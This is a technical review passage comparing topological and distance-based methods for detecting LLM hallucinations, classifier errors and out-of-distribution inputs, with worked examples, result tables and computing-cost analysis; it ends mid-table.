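HalluZig achieved over 98% of its final F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies, using only the first 70% of the model's layers. This could save some computation, but it doesn't give an earlier warning, because HalluZig analyses text that already exists.

An easy way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector that uses a model's internal states. The detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length groups, so length can't explain most of its performance.

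### Measuring how closely an answer follows its prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a method designed for models that answer from documents in their prompt. It is based on the assumption that a faithful answer stays closely connected to the prompt. Unlike HalluZig, TOHA treats each attention head separately, which matters because most of the signal may come from a few heads.

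For each attention head, TOHA defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero and adds up the lengths of the H0 bars to get the topological divergence. Bazarova and colleagues prove that this sum equals the total length of the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. TOHA divides the sum by the number of answer tokens.

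Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives 0.7 of its attention to a prompt token, and the second gives 0.6 of its attention to the first. The links have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the divergence is 0.7, or 0.35 per token. If the largest attention weight from either answer token to any prompt token were only 0.1, the links would have lengths 0.9 and 0.4, and the divergence would be 1.3, or 0.65 per token. TOHA treats the higher value as a sign of hallucination.

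TOHA uses about 100 labelled answers to choose up to ten attention heads, then averages their scores. It can also work without labels by using four heads known to copy text from earlier in the sequence. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, switching to these four heads lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.89 for Llama-2-7B, but from 0.89 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B.

Bazarova and colleagues also compared TOHA with a linear probe, a simple classifier usually trained on hidden states, and gave both 100 labelled examples. The results below are for Llama-2-13B. Maximum entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token.

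| Dataset | TOHA | Linear probe | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| XSum (very short summaries) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

TOHA is clearly better on CoQA and SQuAD, but all three methods perform close to chance on the news summaries. This is good evidence that TOHA works better when there are few labels. It doesn't show that TOHA would beat a probe trained on thousands of answers, because 100 examples are very few for a classifier with thousands of inputs.

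Dividing by the number of answer tokens stops the score from growing just because an answer is long. This only partly controls for length, since the average link may also be longer or shorter in long answers. To test transfer, Bazarova and colleagues chose Mistral's heads on one dataset and tried them on others. Performance on both summary datasets stayed within the usual variation, though it had little room to fall on the news summaries.

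A simpler score might capture much of the same signal. Linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most also connects the whole answer to the prompt, so the total length of these links is never less than the divergence and may often be close to it. Bazarova and colleagues found that the divergence did better than several other attention statistics, often by a wide margin, but they didn't test this one.

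Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found a strong alternative in attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. They measured the average attention each token receives from later tokens, kept the largest values in each head and trained a logistic regression on them. This method did best in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, against competitors that included the topological divergence. They argue that the divergence also partly reflects sinks, because tokens that receive strong attention provide short links. Their method needs more labels than TOHA, but with enough of them it seems to work better than building a spanning tree.

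### Checking code before running it

The best length controls come from work on code generation. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as hallucinated if it fails its tests. It computes the topological divergence between prompt and program in both directions, for H1 as well as H0, and trains a classifier on the values from every attention head.

They divided these values by the length of the prompt or program, and also tested each length as a detector by itself. They kept all solutions to a programming problem on the same side of the split. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the results were:

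| Benchmark | CodeTD | Best other attention method | Program length | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.864 | 0.817 | 0.585 | 0.580 |
| MBPP | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.554 | 0.495 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.692 | 0.676 | 0.547 | 0.549 |

Length doesn't explain most of CodeTD's performance here. The method also helped choose the best of several solutions to the same problem, so it must do more than recognise difficult problems. CodeTD classifiers trained on HumanEval did worse on MBPP than those trained on MBPP, and vice versa, but they usually transferred better than the other attention methods.

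CodeTD needs labelled failures for training. Its features also include the average attention that tokens give to themselves, which isn't topological, so its lead can't be credited to the barcodes alone. One of its main baselines, a linear classifier on the activations of a separate model, CodeT5, reached 0.631 on HumanEval. This baseline is a weak substitute for a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the code.

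### The shape of written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also form a set of points. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, had eight models solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They split each solution into steps and used a separate model to turn each step into a point, so the method doesn't need the solver's activations. They used H0 and H1 features to predict how well the steps matched a human-written solution.

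Predicting how closely a solution matches the reference is different from predicting whether its final answer is correct, because a valid but unusual proof may match poorly and a solution with one fatal error may match well.

The topological features explained 24% of the variation in this match on average, compared with 6% for simpler graph statistics such as the average path length. But there were many more topological features, and only 180 solutions per model. A standard adjustment for the number of features reduced the figures to 11% and 3%. Both sets of figures measure how well the regression fits the solutions used to build it, and its accuracy on new ones could be lower. The study doesn't compare the barcodes with the number of steps, which could affect both the barcode and the match.

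Tan and colleagues warn that splitting or embedding the steps differently can create or remove loops without changing the argument, so a loop doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning went in a circle. The study doesn't test whether the method catches wrong answers, so operators can't yet rely on it for that.

### The same datasets without topology

Two detectors from 2026 use hidden states without computing a barcode, and both overlap with HalluZig's tests.

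*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) puts the hidden states of a text into a matrix with one column per token and computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the hidden states extend in different directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least a fixed fraction of the largest. If the values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and the fraction is a quarter, the D-Score is 3. A high score means the hidden states spread in many directions, which the researchers expect when a text conflicts with what the model has learned.

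*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) presents LOTUS, which trains a random forest classifier on labelled answers. LOTUS takes the hidden states from nine middle layers and records high and low values of each activation across the answer, along with changes between layers. It compresses these into 896 numbers, which are the classifier's input.

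| Dataset and model | HalluZig | D-Score | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.787 | 0.629 | – |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.789 | 0.670 | – |
| FAVA, Vicuna-7B | 0.792 | 0.639 | – |
| RAGTruth summaries, Llama-2-7B | 0.734 (best run) | 0.573 | – |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.683 | – | 0.854 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.659 | – | 0.892 |

HalluZig does much better than the D-Score, but it learns from labelled examples. The D-Score needs labels only to choose its settings. Raimondi and colleagues report results for the best layer in each model, which makes them somewhat optimistic. LLM-Check's attention score also works without training, and it beat the D-Score on FAVA for all three models. The D-Score can't exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length may influence it. They leave a breakdown by length and a comparison with probes to future work.

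They also asked each model whether the FAVA texts contained hallucinations. When they removed the hallucinated texts that Llama-3-8B had failed to flag, the D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725. The remaining sample was small, but the result suggests that the score works better on errors the model can already recognise than on those it misses, which an operator would also want to catch.

LOTUS scored much higher than HalluZig, but the two studies used different answers, labels and splits. LOTUS used ten answers per question, each at most 64 tokens long, and its labels came from similarity formulas. Its test set also included every question the model had never answered correctly, so recognising difficult questions could raise the AUROC.

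Sharma and colleagues checked this by comparing correct and hallucinated answers only when they responded to the same question. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.827, so most of the performance remained. They also let answers to the same question appear in both training and test data, as the released code of a competing detector did. LOTUS's AUROC rose to 0.944, and the competitor's rose by up to 13 points on other combinations of model and dataset. These checks control for the question but not for answer length. Longer answers tend to have a higher maximum activation, so length may still contribute to the detector's performance.

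Ordinary principal component analysis performed about as well as LOTUS's compression with all the training data, though often worse with less. Even a logistic regression on 64 numbers from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.879 on TruthfulQA. A topological detector therefore has to compete with very simple probes, like those of Cho and colleagues.

On the embedding layer, the same kind of probe already reached 0.823. At this layer, the model has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token and hasn't combined information from different tokens, so the probe's input contains little more than which words are in the answer. Later layers mattered more on TyDiQA, where the answer is in a supplied passage, and the AUROC rose from 0.773 at the embedding layer to 0.890 at the best layer.

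A detector that uses attention or hidden states should therefore also beat one that uses only the text. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026), graphs of correlated neurons detected hallucinations better than word embeddings of the question and answer did in all three models tested. The paper presents this as evidence of a signal rather than as a competitive detector.

Researchers could test whether topology adds anything to a probe by training one classifier on the hidden states and another on the hidden states plus the barcode features, using the same answers and splits. Neither Samaga and colleagues nor Bazarova and colleagues report this test.

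## Topological scores compared with distance-based detectors

Unlike most probes, distance-based detectors don't need labelled failures, and they score each new input individually. Any topological score needs to be compared with them, especially one built on H0, because the length of every finite H0 bar is itself a distance between two points.

### Three distance scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the nearest class average, relative to how much the classes normally spread in that direction. Let h(x) be the activation of input x, μ_c the average activation of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together within the classes. The score is

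M(x) = min over c of √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)].

The inverse of Σ shrinks differences in directions where the classes vary a lot and enlarges them where the classes hardly vary. If the activations varied independently, a gap of 5 would count as 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 5, and as 5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking. The formula treats each class as a single oval cloud with the same shape as the others.

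The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance makes no such assumption. It is the distance from a new activation to the k-th closest training activation:

K(x) = ‖z(x) − z_k‖, where z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖.

The division scales every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters: (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detection gets notably worse without this scaling. *Catalyst* (2026) doesn't scale the activations, and it averages the distances to all k neighbours. *MahaVar* (2026) searches only a random 1% of the training activations, with k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100.

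The Trust Score also uses the model's prediction. It is the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class:

T(x) = d(x, nearest other class) / d(x, predicted class).

Here, the distance to a class is the distance to its closest training point. Unlike with the other two scores, a low value is a warning. A value below 1 means the input is closer to some other class than to the one the model chose.

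The six points from the first section serve as training data again, with 0, 1 and 2 as the left class and 10, 11 and 12 as the right. The class averages are 1 and 11, and the standard deviation within each class is about 0.82. The table leaves out the scaling to length 1, which would make all positive numbers identical.

| New input | Predicted class | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Trust Score |
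|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Right | 11.0 | 8 | 2.25 |
| 6 | Either | 6.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1.5 | Right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the model assigns an input from the middle of the left class to the right class. The first two distances don't change, because they depend only on where the input lies. The Trust Score falls from 17 to 0.06.

This advantage may be small in a model's last layer, where inputs close together usually get the same prediction, as Rair and colleagues found with tweets. A misclassified input then lies among training points of the class the model chose, so its Trust Score is high. The score should be more useful in an earlier layer, where a misclassified input may still lie near its true class.

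### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Variants of the Mahalanobis distance still do well at OOD detection. A multi-scale version performed best in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), which also reports that centre loss, a training method that pulls each class's activations together, makes detection worse. Mahalanobis++, one of the methods in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), scales activations to length 1 before computing the distance, as kNN does.

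But no distance works for every kind of shift. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. The Mahalanobis distance beat scores based on the network's predictions when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled its channels or changed the reference electrode, but it consistently did worse than guessing when they applied a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. This means the filtered recordings tended to lie closer to the class averages than the unaltered ones did.

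Li and colleagues identify two reasons for such failures. First, the activations of familiar and OOD inputs may overlap, as those of the cats and dogs did. To measure the overlap for four ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, they trained a linear classifier on both kinds of activations, although a real detector would never have both to train on. Even this classifier couldn't clearly separate the harder OOD images from familiar ones.

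Second, only a few directions in activation space may distinguish the OOD inputs, and the rest add noise to the distance. When the researchers used OOD images to find the most informative directions and kept only those, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator couldn't choose them in advance. The same noise should affect a barcode computed from distances over all dimensions.

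Li and colleagues' main objection is that a distance-based detector measures whether an input's activations are unusual, and confidence measures whether the model is undecided between the classes it knows, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

Predicting failure is a third problem, as the first section explained. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines it, an OOD detector flags input x when its score s(x, f) reaches a threshold λ. Its output should match a label that is 1 for an OOD input and 0 for a familiar one. The definition doesn't include the correct answer to x.

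Li and colleagues criticise confidence for being low on ambiguous familiar images, but this helps to predict failures. A distance, by contrast, can be high even when the model is correct. The input at 20 has the highest Mahalanobis distance in the table, but the model classifies it correctly if it belongs to the right-hand class.

There is less recent evidence on how well distances predict errors. The Mahalanobis distance predicted errors better than confidence did in all four text-classification tests described below. It scored far below chance in a 2026 test on photographs, but that test has problems.

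### Why the barcode contains nearest-neighbour distances

Kruskal's algorithm goes through the pairs of points from closest to farthest, and each edge it keeps ends an H0 bar of the same length. Every point's nearest-neighbour distance is therefore the length of some H0 bar.

1. Take any point x and its nearest neighbour y.
2. Every other pair that includes x is at least as long as x–y. If there is a tie, let y be the neighbour whose pair the algorithm reaches first.
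3. When the algorithm reaches x–y, it hasn't yet linked x to anything, so x is still a cluster of its own.
4. The edge x–y therefore joins two separate clusters. The algorithm keeps it, and a bar of that length ends.

Each point has an edge to its nearest neighbour, and two points share one edge if each is the other's nearest neighbour. No more than two points can share an edge, so a set of n points has at least n/2 of these edges among its n − 1 bars, which is more than half. In Datta and colleagues' batches of 150 images, at least 75 of the 149 bars were nearest-neighbour distances within the batch. The remaining bars measure the gaps between larger clusters.

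A topological detector can add one new input to a fixed set of training points and record the distance at which it first joins a cluster. With the same scaling, this is exactly the kNN distance with k = 1, so the topological score adds no information beyond it.

A topological score could instead record the distance at which the new input joins a cluster of at least m training points. Suppose we add a seventh training point at 20, perhaps a mislabelled example, and the new input is at 20.5. Its nearest neighbour is only 0.5 away, so a detector with k = 1 would classify it as normal. With m = 3, the topological score would flag it, because it doesn't join a large enough cluster until the distance reaches 8. kNN with k = 3 would also flag it, because its third-closest training point is 9.5 away.

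The two scores differ more when training points form a long, thin chain. H0 treats points connected by short steps as one cluster, however long the chain is, while a kNN distance with a large k rises where the points are sparse. It isn't obvious which score better indicates failure.

### An odd input between two clusters

Most of the batch studies don't use these individual distances. They average all the bars, and an average can move in the wrong direction.

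The six points have a mean lifetime of 2.4. An input at 20 adds another bar of length 8 and raises the mean to 20/6, or 3.33. A monitor that raises an alarm when the mean is high could detect this. But an input at 6, in the middle of the empty gap, lowers the mean to 2.0, as the first section showed, so the batch looks more ordinary by this measure than it did before.

The nearest-neighbour distance detects both inputs, since it is 8 for the first and 4 for the second, compared with 1 for every training point. The input at 6 may be more worrying, because it lies halfway between the classes, where a classifier is likely to be unsure.

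If the monitor also raised an alarm when the mean was unusually low, it would flag an ordinary input at 1.5, which has the same effect on the mean. If it watched the longest bar, it would miss the new input at 20 instead, because the longest bar stays at 8.

In a batch of 150, a single input would hardly move the mean. But many inputs that bridged the gaps between clusters could lower it, even though all of them were unusual.

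### Images that merge late in HOLE

Athreya and Rosen's *HOLE* (2025) keeps the connection between bars and individual inputs. Their software tracks the H0 clusters of a layer's activations and shows which inputs each cluster contains. One of its four purposes is to find outliers, which they define as points that stay isolated or merge very late. They suggest that the network may represent these inputs poorly.

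They acknowledge that H0 contains essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. They see their contribution as the linked diagrams and the comparisons across layers, distance measures and damaged versions of a model.

Late merging can reveal a small group of odd inputs that nearest-neighbour distances within a batch would miss. Suppose a batch contains the six familiar points and two odd inputs at 20 and 20.5. Each odd input has a neighbour 0.5 away, so neither looks isolated. The pair doesn't join the other points until the distance reaches 8, so a user would see a small cluster that merges late. A detector that measured distances to the training data instead of the batch would also catch both inputs, at distances of 8 and 8.5.

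The main experiment used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 96.0%. Athreya and Rosen took 200 test images, 20 per class, and measured the cosine distance between their activations, which depends only on direction. To choose the scale at which to show the clusters, they used two measures:

- purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster;
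- homogeneity, the share of images that lie in the largest group of their class within a single cluster.

The software picks the scale with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Both measures require the true classes, so a monitor couldn't choose the scale this way for new inputs. Athreya and Rosen mention choosing the scale by the largest gap between merges as a possible alternative.

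In the early and middle layers, homogeneity stayed near 0.05, the lowest possible value, which occurs when each of the 200 images is its own cluster. Homogeneity rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, the last layer. Isolation is therefore not a warning sign in the earlier layers, because nearly every image there was isolated at the chosen scale.

Even in layer 11, most outliers can't have been errors. A homogeneity of 0.87 means that about 26 of the 200 images lay outside their class's main cluster. At 96% accuracy, one would expect about eight errors, so even if all eight were among the 26, the classifier would have been right on about two thirds of the 26. An image that the network mistakes for another class may also merge early with that class. Its merging distance would then look normal, although a user who knows the labels would see a point of the wrong colour.

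Athreya and Rosen's main experiments don't test whether late-merging images are misclassified more often. The experiment in which they replaced 10% of the pixels with black or white specks would suit such a test well, because accuracy fell to 62.0% and a sample of 200 images should therefore contain about 76 errors. They report that the clusters expanded and overlapped, which describes the whole set but doesn't identify the images the model got wrong.

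### Unfamiliar text: attention barcodes against activations

Few studies compare a topological score with a distance-based one on the same inputs. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) comes close to a controlled comparison because it applies the same kNN and Mahalanobis formulas to two descriptions of each text.

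The first description is topological. For each of BERT's 144 attention heads, they drew a graph of the tokens in which stronger attention meant a shorter distance, and computed its barcode. For H0 to H3, they recorded the entropy of the bars and two measures of their size. The second description is the final activations of the marker that BERT places at the start of every text. Researchers often use these activations as a summary of the whole text.

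The familiar texts were headlines and abstracts about politics and entertainment from the news site HuffPost. The table gives AUROCs for the distance to the fifth-nearest familiar text, first for the original BERT and then for a version fine-tuned to tell the two topics apart.

| Unfamiliar texts | Barcodes, original | Activations, original | Barcodes, fine-tuned | Activations, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
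| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.958 | 0.771 |
| News abstracts (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.551 | 0.947 |
| HuffPost business news | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.884 |

The barcodes perform clearly better on film reviews but worse on the other two sources. With the Mahalanobis distance, the better method is the same in all six comparisons.

Pollano and colleagues attribute the split to what the activations and barcodes capture. The activations reflect the subject, so a film review looks similar to entertainment news. The barcodes reflect grammar and the flow of the text, so they can be used to detect the rambling style of many reviews but not a news story about an unfamiliar subject. In one example, the nearest neighbour of an abstract about sandstorms was a story about cuts to foreign food aid.

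Text length may explain much of the barcodes' success. A text with n tokens has n − 1 finite H0 bars, and their entropy can't exceed log₂(n − 1), which is 3.2 for ten tokens and 8.2 for 300. Film reviews tend to be much longer than a headline with a short abstract, while Pollano and colleagues note that the CNN abstracts are similar in length to the familiar texts. A word count would be a useful baseline, as it is for hallucination detectors.

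The comparison also changes two things at once, because the barcodes use attention from every layer while the activations come only from the last one. Comparing the barcodes with ordinary statistics of the same attention graphs would show whether the barcodes were necessary. All the labels describe where a text came from, so the results don't show whether barcodes or activations are better at detecting BERT's errors.

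### BERT's own mistakes

*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* does examine model errors. The researchers fine-tuned BERT models on four tasks. Three involved judging whether a sentence is acceptable in English, Italian or Russian, and the fourth was telling human writing from GPT-2 text. They then trained a small network to use the attention graphs to estimate how much to trust each answer.

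The evaluation removes the least trusted answers step by step and records the accuracy of the rest. Each number below is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the model's initial accuracy. Random removal would score about zero, and the last row gives the score for a perfect ranking.

| Method | English | Italian | Russian | Human or GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.122 |
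| Mahalanobis distance | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Small network on BERT's activations | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Small network on attention features | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.132 |
| The same with cross-barcodes | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.139 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

Without cross-barcodes, the attention features perform about as well as the Mahalanobis distance: better on two tasks, the same on one and worse on one. Cross-barcodes compare two attention heads and record features present in one head's graph but not the other's at the same threshold. Adding them puts the topological method ahead on all four tasks, by 0.004 to 0.015.

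Part of that lead may come from how the researchers chose pairs of heads. They tried many pairs and kept the cross-barcodes that helped most, up to five. Their data summary lists only training and test sets, so they may have chosen the pairs by their results on the test sentences. The English test set has 527 sentences, so an accuracy of 85% would mean about 79 errors, few enough for such a choice to matter. The paper doesn't give margins of error.

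The small network also learned from BERT's right and wrong answers, whereas the Mahalanobis distance used only the ordinary training labels. The third row is a better control because it uses the same kind of network on BERT's activations, and the attention features did better than the activations on every task. This suggests that attention contains information about errors that the network couldn't extract from the activations. It doesn't show how much of that information is topological, because the features also include the number of edges and the attention paid to the previous token and to punctuation.

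### Tampered images, with a control for topology

*An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* compares H0 barcodes with the Mahalanobis distance and with local intrinsic dimension, which uses nearby points to estimate how many directions the data vary in. The researchers used three kinds of attack on image classifiers for four datasets. For each image, they built an activation graph like the one used for topological uncertainty, but covering the whole network.

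The "under-optimized" edges they kept are those whose weights grew little during training. An operator would therefore need the network's weights from before training, which many users of a finished model don't have.

The barcodes beat both alternatives for every attack on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier was a ResNet, the results were similar. The researchers also included a control that most studies lack, a detector that used the strengths of the same connections without a barcode. On the small LeNet classifiers, this detector was competitive with the two established methods, so much of the signal there came from the choice of connections. It did worse on larger networks, which is good evidence that the barcode helped there.

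This is the strongest result for topology among these comparisons, but it concerns images that an attacker has altered to push them across a decision boundary. The resulting activations may be quite different from those of an ordinary mistake.

In Girrbach and colleagues' tests on batches of corrupted images, MAGDiff, a weighted distance between activations, came between topological uncertainty and deep graph persistence.

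### A confidence baseline at chance level

A new method can also look good because the baselines did unusually badly. The comparison in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) is an example, although the method isn't topological. Arunan trained a detector to recognise misclassified CIFAR-10 images from the way activations change between layers.

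The classifier was a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy. Arunan reports an AUROC of 0.505 for confidence and 0.327 for the Mahalanobis distance. Five other established methods scored between 0.502 and 0.557. The new detector averaged 0.790 over three training runs, which scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962.

Arunan says the baselines performed poorly because correct and incorrect answers come from the same kind of images, which makes errors harder to detect than OOD inputs. But Hendrycks and Gimpel faced the same difficulty on the same dataset, and confidence still scored 0.93. That score would have beaten the new detector's average and two of its three runs.

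A value near 0.5 for confidence on CIFAR-10 errors suggests a fault in the evaluation, such as labels that don't match the classifier's mistakes. The Mahalanobis distance ranked the images backwards, since reversing it would have given 0.673. Arunan also trained and evaluated the detector on misclassified images from the validation set, without describing how the training and evaluation images were kept apart. If they overlapped, the high scores could be partly due to the detector memorizing images.

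Lacombe and colleagues' comparison raised a similar concern, with confidence AUROCs as low as 0.011. Before claiming any improvement, researchers should check the confidence baseline against published values for a similar model, which takes little effort.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would give both kinds of score the same information, so that any difference in their results comes from the topology. One could run it on an ordinary image classifier as follows.

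1. Choose one layer and one set of training activations, and scale them in the same way for every method.
2. Take new labelled images and mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong. Test OOD detection separately, with its own labels.
3. Give each image a confidence, a Mahalanobis distance, a kNN distance, a Trust Score and a topological score, such as the distance at which it joins a cluster of at least m training points. Choose k, m and all other settings on separate images.
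4. Compare the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. If the topological method learns from known errors, train an equally flexible classifier on the distances, with the same examples.
5. Train one error predictor on confidence and the three distance scores, and another on these plus the topological score. Compare the two on images that neither has seen.

The last step matters most, because a topological score could have a high AUROC only because it carries the same information as the kNN distance. It could also have a lower AUROC than the kNN distance and still be useful, if it detected different errors. Another simple check is to group images with nearly equal confidence and kNN distance, and test whether the topological score still ranks wrong answers above right ones within each group.

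For a method that can score only batches, the fair comparison is with distance scores averaged over the same batches.

The test also needs enough errors. A model with 94% accuracy on 10,000 images makes about 600 errors, and a measured AUROC of 0.93 would then have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With eight errors among 200 images, the margin would be about 12 points, which is larger than most of the differences between detectors the test would need to measure.

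## Computing cost, sampling and stability at scale

A topological score that passed such a test would also have to be practical to compute. The largest barcodes discussed so far describe 4,096 prompts each, while ImageNet has more than a million training images. With that much data, an analyst usually has to work with a sample, which can easily miss rare failures.

### Why loops cost more than clusters

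In a Vietoris–Rips complex, every set of points eventually forms a block, so n points produce 2ⁿ − 1 blocks, or about 10⁴⁵ for one of Datta and colleagues' batches of 150 images. They could still compute their barcodes because H0 and H1 don't require the larger blocks. Clusters (H0) depend only on edges, while loops (H1) also depend on the triangles that fill them. Cavities (H2) also require tetrahedra.

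| Points | Possible edges (for H0) | Possible triangles (for H1) | Possible tetrahedra (for H2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 11,175 | 551,300 | 20 million |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion | 11.7 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10²² |

The pairwise distances of a million points fill about 2 terabytes at 4 bytes each. H0 can be computed without holding them all in memory by using Prim's algorithm, which grows the minimum spanning tree one point at a time and stores only each remaining point's shortest distance to the tree. The algorithm still has to compute all 500 billion distances. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020) point out in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* that no known method for loops or cavities is as efficient as the one for H0.

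To track loops, a program must also work out which triangle fills which loop. Take the square from the first section, with sides a, b, c and d entering in that order at r = 1. At r = 1.41 a diagonal e enters, along with two triangles, one with edges a, b and e and the other with edges c, d and e. For each triangle, the program finds the edge that entered last. Both triangles give e, so the program pairs e with the first triangle and then adds the first triangle's edges to the second's, cancelling any edge that occurs twice. That leaves a, b, c and d, the outline of the square, of which d entered last. The loop that d completed at r = 1 therefore ends at r = 1.41. The pair of e and the first triangle has a lifetime of zero and produces no bar.

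With billions of triangles, these additions take a long time. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) gives a bound on the computing time for loops that grows with the sixth power of the number of points, so doubling the points could multiply the time by 64. Real data usually take much less time, but Naitzat and colleagues still needed tens of seconds to compute a single Betti number for a set of MNIST digits with five coordinates per point, and 30 minutes with 50.

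### Faster software and distance cutoffs

*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) presents a program that avoids much of this work. The program recomputes each block's list of neighbours when needed instead of storing it, and it recognises most zero-lifetime pairs without any additions. The second technique saves a lot of work because nearly all pairs have zero lifetime. For 2,000 points from a scan of a dragon figure, only 576 of about 1.39 million H1 pairs produced a bar.

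| Test data | Features | Distance cutoff | Ripser | Fastest other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 points (dragon) | Up to H1 | None | 2.4 s, 97 MB | 95 s, 8.0 GB |
| 4,096 rotation-like matrices | Up to H3 | 1.4 | 43 s, 1.1 GB | 159 s, 14.9 GB |
| 50,000 points on a torus | Up to H2 | 0.15 | 117 s, 8.0 GB | 571 s, 22.7 GB |

The last two tests were feasible because the program ignored all distances above a cutoff, but a cutoff can also remove the bars an analyst wants. The two large loops of the torus form when neighbouring points connect and don't fill in until the distance exceeds 1, so with a cutoff of 0.15 an analyst can see that they exist but not how long they last. For H0, a cutoff leaves distant clusters unconnected, so the analyst can't see how far apart they are.

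By default, Ripser uses a cutoff that doesn't change the result. Each point has a distance to the point farthest from it, and the cutoff is the smallest of these distances. At this scale, one point has an edge to every other, so no loop or cavity remains. For the six points on a line, the cutoff is 10, and all the finite bars have ended by 8.

Zhang and colleagues moved the search for zero-lifetime pairs to a graphics processor, which can check many pairs at once. Their program, Ripser++, was 5.5 to 31 times faster than Ripser on six datasets. For 1,088 points, computing homology up to H2 took 7 seconds instead of 147, but needed 11 GB of graphics memory. Ripser has since adopted part of the same shortcut, which cut its time on the 4,096 matrices from 67 to 44 seconds, so the gap is probably smaller now.

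If computing time grows in proportion to the number of triangles, a 30-fold speed-up allows only about three times as many points.

### Nearest-neighbour search on the same data

A million activations with 512 coordinates each take up about 2 GB. To compute the kNN distance of a new input, a detector measures at most a million distances, rather than the 500 billion between all pairs of stored activations. Approximate nearest-neighbour search checks only a small part of the data, for example by following links in a neighbour graph built in advance, but it may occasionally miss the closest point. By contrast, adding one input to the 4,096 points used to compute an H1 barcode introduces up to 8.4 million new triangles.

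The same search can speed up H0. *PLDiv* (2026), which measures the diversity of datasets, links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for the spanning tree among those links only. *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (2025) keeps only the edges below a cutoff. If these edges connect all the points, the H0 bars are exact, because Kruskal's algorithm finishes before it needs a longer edge. With a nearest-neighbour graph, the bars may not be exact even if the graph is connected, because it can lack the shortest edge between two clusters when the points at both ends have enough closer neighbours.

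A spanning tree also gives the distances at which loops appear, since every edge outside the tree creates a loop. It can't replace the H1 lifetimes because it doesn't show when those loops vanish.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose a model has one failure group, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of its inputs. The table shows how much of that group a random sample would contain. The last column uses the minimum of 15 inputs per group from *Fibers of Failure*.

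| Sample size | Expected inputs from the group | Chance of none | Chance of at least 15 |
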